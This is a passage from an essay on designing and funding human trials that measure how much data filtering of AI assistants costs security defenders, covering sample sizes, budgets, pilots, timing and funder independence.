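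The same arithmetic applies to a trial of document search. In the earlier invented example, filtering gave a time ratio of 1.20 without search and 1.05 with it. Detecting that difference would take 436 people in each of four arms. If each analyst used both the filtered and unfiltered assistants, and researchers assigned each person to work either with or without search, the total would fall from 1,744 people to 358. A developer with a smaller budget should probably decide which version it plans to offer and test only that one.

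### Should these studies test hypotheses at all?

Romero-Severson and colleagues would object to most of these calculations. After their ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, they concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, that outcomes are too hard to measure, and that most studies will be too small to have real statistical power. They also say that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would prefer a detailed record of how people use the AI and what mistakes they make at each stage, and would give direct observation as much weight as the numbers.

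While designing the pilot, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. Observation showed that it often told volunteers to press a red button on laboratory equipment that had no red button, a problem that a success rate would not have revealed. In a defender trial, observation might similarly show that analysts lose most of their time because the filtered assistant confuses two common attack techniques. The developer could then restore the text about those techniques, which a time ratio alone would not identify.

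Romero-Severson and colleagues still want larger studies where possible, because these capture more kinds of behavior. As a rough guide, they suggest a minimum number of participants with AI equal to 1 divided by the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people with AI, which they consider enough to detect success that occurs about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, there is only a 63% chance of observing even one such success, and researchers would need 299 people for a 95% chance.

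Variation between people is a reason to run a larger trial, and the SDs in the formulas already account for it. Readers will also draw conclusions even if a paper leaves out the statistics. Someone who reads that three of five people succeeded with AI and one of five without it will probably infer that AI helped, whether or not the paper tests the difference. McCaslin and colleagues accept that cost often keeps studies small and that small studies can still be informative, but they ask researchers not to overstate the results and to make clear what the study had enough power to show.

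The objection is persuasive for a pilot with ten novices but less so for a defender trial, because most experienced analysts can finish the tasks and researchers can time and score their work. A developer's decision whether to release a filtered model is also close to yes-or-no, and the developer needs to know how large the loss might be.

Researchers can meet much of the objection by estimating the size of the effect instead of only testing whether there is one. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended this, and *Principles and Guidelines* takes the same view while also asking for chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain the result. A trial can then aim for a confidence interval of a chosen width:

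People in total = 1.96² × variance of one person's estimated effect ÷ (log of the factor allowed on either side)²

In the crossover, that variance is 0.2025. For the interval to extend no more than a factor of 1.10 in either direction, researchers need about 86 people, provided the pool of tasks is large. A measured time ratio of 1.20 would then have an interval from 1.09 to 1.32. With 48 people, the interval would run from 1.06 to 1.36, so the developer would know that filtering slows analysts down, but not whether the slowdown is minor or serious.

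## Cost, timing and how long a result stays valid

The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to an essay that one of the trial's organizers wrote for METR. That is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. Each participant was scheduled for 39 four-hour sessions, or nearly 24,000 hours across all participants, so the trial cost about $80 per scheduled participant-hour.

The essay compares this with the estimated costs of two biology benchmarks, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model, while a trial needs new participants each time. But models have beaten most benchmarks within months, which brings the yearly costs closer together.

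The organizer found it harder to get skilled staff than money, especially people who can run day-to-day operations. Four people spent over a year on the Active Site trial, which included designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. A defender trial done at a desk needs no laboratory, but the organizer expects studies of experts to be substantially harder to run than studies of novices.

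### A budget for a desk-based trial

If each defender works 16 hours at $200 an hour, pay would come to about $154,000 for the smallest crossover trial, with 48 people, and $560,000 for one with 175 people.

Pay rates suggest that $200 is generous. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that security analysts earned a median of $62.11 an hour in May 2025, and that the top tenth earned more than $199,850 a year, or about $96 an hour. *From Hype to ROI* multiplies base pay by 1.43 to include the employer's spending on benefits and payroll taxes. By that method, a typical analyst costs about $89 an hour.

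Researchers who need experts for a few days pay more. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, an advertisement for a study of hacking tasks, offers up to $100 an hour. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent* advertises a Stanford project that offers experts a flat $2,000 for about ten hours, or about $200 an hour. These rates are all for security work, so researchers would have to find out separately what a biosafety officer or vaccine researcher would accept.

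The budget below is for a crossover trial that has a pool of 24 hazard-dependent tasks and needs 79 people. The researchers recruit 93 to allow for dropout, and they add 12 control tasks. Each person does eight hazard-dependent tasks and four control tasks over two days. The costs are invented but plausible.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 93 people × 16 hours × $200 | $297,600 |
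| Task writing | 36 tasks × 30 hours × $200 | $216,000 |
| Grading | 948 pieces of work × 2 graders × 20 minutes, at $200 an hour | $126,400 |
| Secure computing | Servers for both assistants, study laptops, an isolated network | $100,000 |
| Ethics review, vetting and security review | Fees and outside reviewers | $50,000 |
| Staff | 4 people × 1 year × $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Total before the second model | | $1,590,000 |

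Staff account for half of the total. Halving participants' pay would save only 9%, and it could discourage people from taking part, as METR's pay cut probably did. A trial to show that a loss is acceptably small costs much more. The version with 346 people would need $1.1 million for participants alone.

Researchers should also budget for sessions they may have to discard. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes about 460 task attempts by paid professionals, of which the researchers used 286. They excluded failed attempts, attempts at tasks outside the study, and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. A defender trial should discard a smaller share, because it would keep failed attempts and count failure as an outcome.

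### The cost of the second model

This budget assumes that a developer supplies both assistants. Training one for the trial at the scale of the leading models could cost far more than everything else. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models. If training an unfiltered counterpart cost a fifth of that, or about $100 million, it would cost 63 times as much as the rest of the trial. Spending has grown a great deal since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, although only part of that would have gone into training.

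A twin should cost less than the original because the developer has already designed the model. In an older analysis, Epoch AI attributed 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a leading model to research staff and most of the rest to hardware. The developer could reuse the staff's work but would have to pay for the hardware time again.

Removable modules can reduce this cost. Roland and colleagues report that GRAM, their method for building a network with modules that can be switched off, needed a fifth of the training computation that filtering did. They compared one GRAM training run with five filtering runs, because filtering requires a separate model for each of the five combinations of topics they tested. A defender trial needs only two assistants, so GRAM would at most halve the training computation.

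GRAM makes the trial much cheaper only if the developer uses it for a model it was already going to train. A developer that already has a filtered model would save nothing, because it would need one more training run to build either an unfiltered twin or a GRAM network. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that adopting GRAM would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. But the developer could combine four modules in 16 ways and use the same network for trials in several professions.

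The cheapest option is to train an adapter on top of the existing filtered model. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, the text on all four restricted topics amounted to 1% of the general text, so training the adapter should cost a small fraction of a full run. But an adapter may learn less than a true twin. A developer that plans to offer vetted defenders an unfiltered model will already have both models, so it needs none of these methods.

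### Cheaper steps before a full trial

Before spending $1.6 million, researchers can run a model-only screen, in which both assistants attempt the tasks without human help. The computing costs very little. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself, solved all the hacking challenges from RAND's human trial for less than $20 in total.

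People's time costs more. Suppose two assistants each attempt 12 tasks ten times, producing 240 answers. A grader who spends 20 minutes on each answer would need 80 hours, which would cost $16,000. Writing the tasks would cost $72,000, but the researchers could reuse them in the full trial.

A screen can raise a false alarm if defenders can easily find the facts that the filtered assistant lacks. It can also miss a real loss. For example, both assistants might write a good incident report from a complete case file, but only the full-knowledge one might give useful answers when an analyst asks what to look for next. The Active Site trial shows how much a model's test scores can differ from its effect on users. According to the organizer's essay, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet novices with access to such models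 were no more likely to complete the main laboratory sequence than those without it.

The next step is a small pilot with people. Paying twelve analysts would cost about $38,000, and grading their work would cost another $19,000. A pilot can show whether the full-knowledge assistant helps at all, and researchers can watch what analysts do when the filtered one fails. But it gives a poor estimate of how much filtering slows analysts down. If the slowdown is 20%, a pilot of this size has only a 29% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, given the variation assumed for the crossover design.

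A developer that ran the full trial only after a statistically significant pilot result would therefore miss most slowdowns of that size. A more sensible rule is to continue to the full trial if the measured time ratio is above 1.05. The full trial would then run about 85% of the time if the true slowdown was 20%, and about 35% of the time if there was none. Researchers should also continue if the pilot reports are noticeably less complete or contain more serious errors, whatever the time ratio.

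If neither the screen nor the pilot shows a gap, it is reasonable to spend the money on a different filter or profession. The lack of a gap doesn't show that the filter is harmless, so a developer that wants to claim the loss is acceptable still has to run the large non-inferiority trial. Promising early results are a reason to run that trial.

Forecasting surveys are another cheap method that can help researchers decide what to test. Before the Active Site results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Researchers could ask defenders and developers to predict the time ratio and say what they would do at different values. If nobody would change their plans at any plausible value, the trial isn't worth running.

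Surveys are less useful for measuring the productivity loss. METR (2026) considers them a cheap complement to other evidence, but a flawed one, mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions. Estimating a filter's effect would be even harder for defenders who have never used matched assistants with and without the filter.

A developer could also learn from a phased release. One of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that companies often give a new product to some customers before others, which makes a comparison inexpensive. For example, a developer could switch half of its hospital customers, chosen at random, to a filtered assistant two months before the rest and compare how long security teams in each group take to close incidents. It would probably learn little about the quality of their work, and it wouldn't see the questions people took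 to another company's assistant.

### Why results arrive late

According to the organizer's essay, AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The trial's last session was in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

RAND's trial of hacking skills became outdated even faster. The trial ended in January 2026, and RAND published the results on May 28. Nearly all participants failed the harder challenges, with or without AI. Four weeks after publication, Sperisen and colleagues reported that Claude Code had solved every challenge in under an hour, using models that were publicly available by April. A person with no particular security knowledge could have written the prompts.

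Better models don't explain the whole change, because the participants had used chatbots and Claude Code is an agent. But the comparison shows that by the time the trial was published, its main result no longer described what an attacker could do with AI.

Developers can loosen a classifier after release, but they choose a data filter before pretraining starts. A defender trial of the finished model therefore comes too late to change that model's training data. It can still influence the next model if the results arrive before the developer prepares that model's data, so researchers should plan the trial around that date.

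The developer also needs a way to respond if the trial finds a serious loss soon after release. With removable modules or a restricted document library, the developer could restore the knowledge for vetted defenders fairly quickly. Without either, defenders might have to wait for another model. Releasing the full-knowledge model's weights to everyone would also be quick, but the developer could never take them back.

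### Which findings outlast the model

In a defender trial, results about the work and the people who do it should stay valid longer than results about a particular pair of assistants. The table gives rough judgments because nobody has repeated such a trial.

| Finding | How long it is likely to hold |
|---|---|
| Which tasks depend on the filtered knowledge | Years, unless the job itself changes |
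| How long defenders take without AI | Years, unless they lose practice at working alone |
| How much results vary between people and tasks | Long enough to plan the next few trials |
| Document search restores most of the loss | Probably for later models too, if they use documents at least as well |
| Document search restores little of the loss | Perhaps only until models search better |
| The time ratio | Until the assistants or people's use of them change substantially |
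| The loss is within the margin | Only for the assistants in the trial |

The time ratio could rise or fall, since larger models tend to lose more to filtering but may also be better at using documents to fill the gaps. Defenders will also change. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that repeating a study with the same people six months later would give different results, because they would be more used to working with AI.

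Results can also become misleading when the baseline changes. The same interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which small changes add up to a large one without being noticed. Suppose a developer filters a little more with each release and tests each assistant only against the one before. If defenders take 8% longer with each release than with the last, the loss might seem acceptable in every trial, but after four releases they would take 36% longer than necessary. Researchers should therefore always include a current full-knowledge assistant in the comparison.

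Researchers can keep a result up to date cheaply by rerunning the model-only screen on each new pair of assistants, using tasks they have never published. They could decide in advance to run a new human trial if the gap between the two assistants' scores changes by a large amount, or if either assistant starts to complete tasks without human help that it used to fail. After a single trial, researchers would know little about how a gap in scores translates into lost working time, but they would learn more with each repeat trial.

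### Running trials twice a year

In an essay, the organizer of the Active Site trial proposes something similar for misuse research. Developers would keep running quick tests on every model, while separate in-depth trials, perhaps two a year, would check whether those tests predict what people can do. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem.

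Repeating a defender trial would cost less than running the first one. In the invented budget, a second trial in the same year needs new participants, new grading and perhaps a dozen replacement tasks, which together cost $496,000. The total for the year would be about $2.1 million if the same four people could run both trials. That may be optimistic, because the Active Site team needed more than a year to run one trial. The organizer does expect later trials to be faster.

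The essay also suggests a continuous trial, in which new participants join as new models appear. This could work well for studying filtering if researchers randomly split each new group between the current pair of assistants. Defenders who join in December may be better at using AI than those who joined in June, but that difference would affect both arms equally.

### Who should pay

Developers are the obvious funders, but they have an interest in the result. A company that already filters its data would want the trial to show a small loss, while a competitor that doesn't would want a large one. The defenders' employers would benefit most from an accurate answer, but few hospitals or health agencies could justify paying $1.6 million for it. Paskov and colleagues argue that public and philanthropic funders are best placed to support evaluations that no single organization has an incentive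 to pay for. The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned the RAND trial, and the organizer's essay suggests that such institutes could run trials or that AI companies could pool contributions.

Active Site received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers; Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. When the Forum announced the study in *Latest from the FMF*, it promised that an independent board of experts would review the results before publication and decide when to release them. Hong and colleagues disclose that the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. They say the funders had no authority over the study's design or how the team ran it.

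Nothing suggests that the funders influenced the findings, and preregistration would have made that difficult. But a board that includes funders is not fully independent, and in a defender trial the industry would have a direct commercial interest in the result. Funders should have no vote on publication. The researchers should also agree on a time limit for the security review, perhaps 60 days, because a result that goes out of date within months loses much of its value during a long review.

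A nonprofit that runs the trial can also have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it evaluates. SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, for example, reports a multi-year philanthropic grant, several industry grants and evaluation projects for leading AI companies. An organization with that mix of income may do excellent work, but it should disclose the income, and someone without such ties should check the choice of tasks and the analysis.

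Even a trial funded only with public money would probably need a developer to supply the models, and the developer could refuse or withdraw them. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said contracts can guarantee researchers the right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues caution that researchers who depend on a developer may have little power to negotiate. Researchers should settle those terms before the model-only screen, because a developer that sees a large gap there might decline to take part in the trial.
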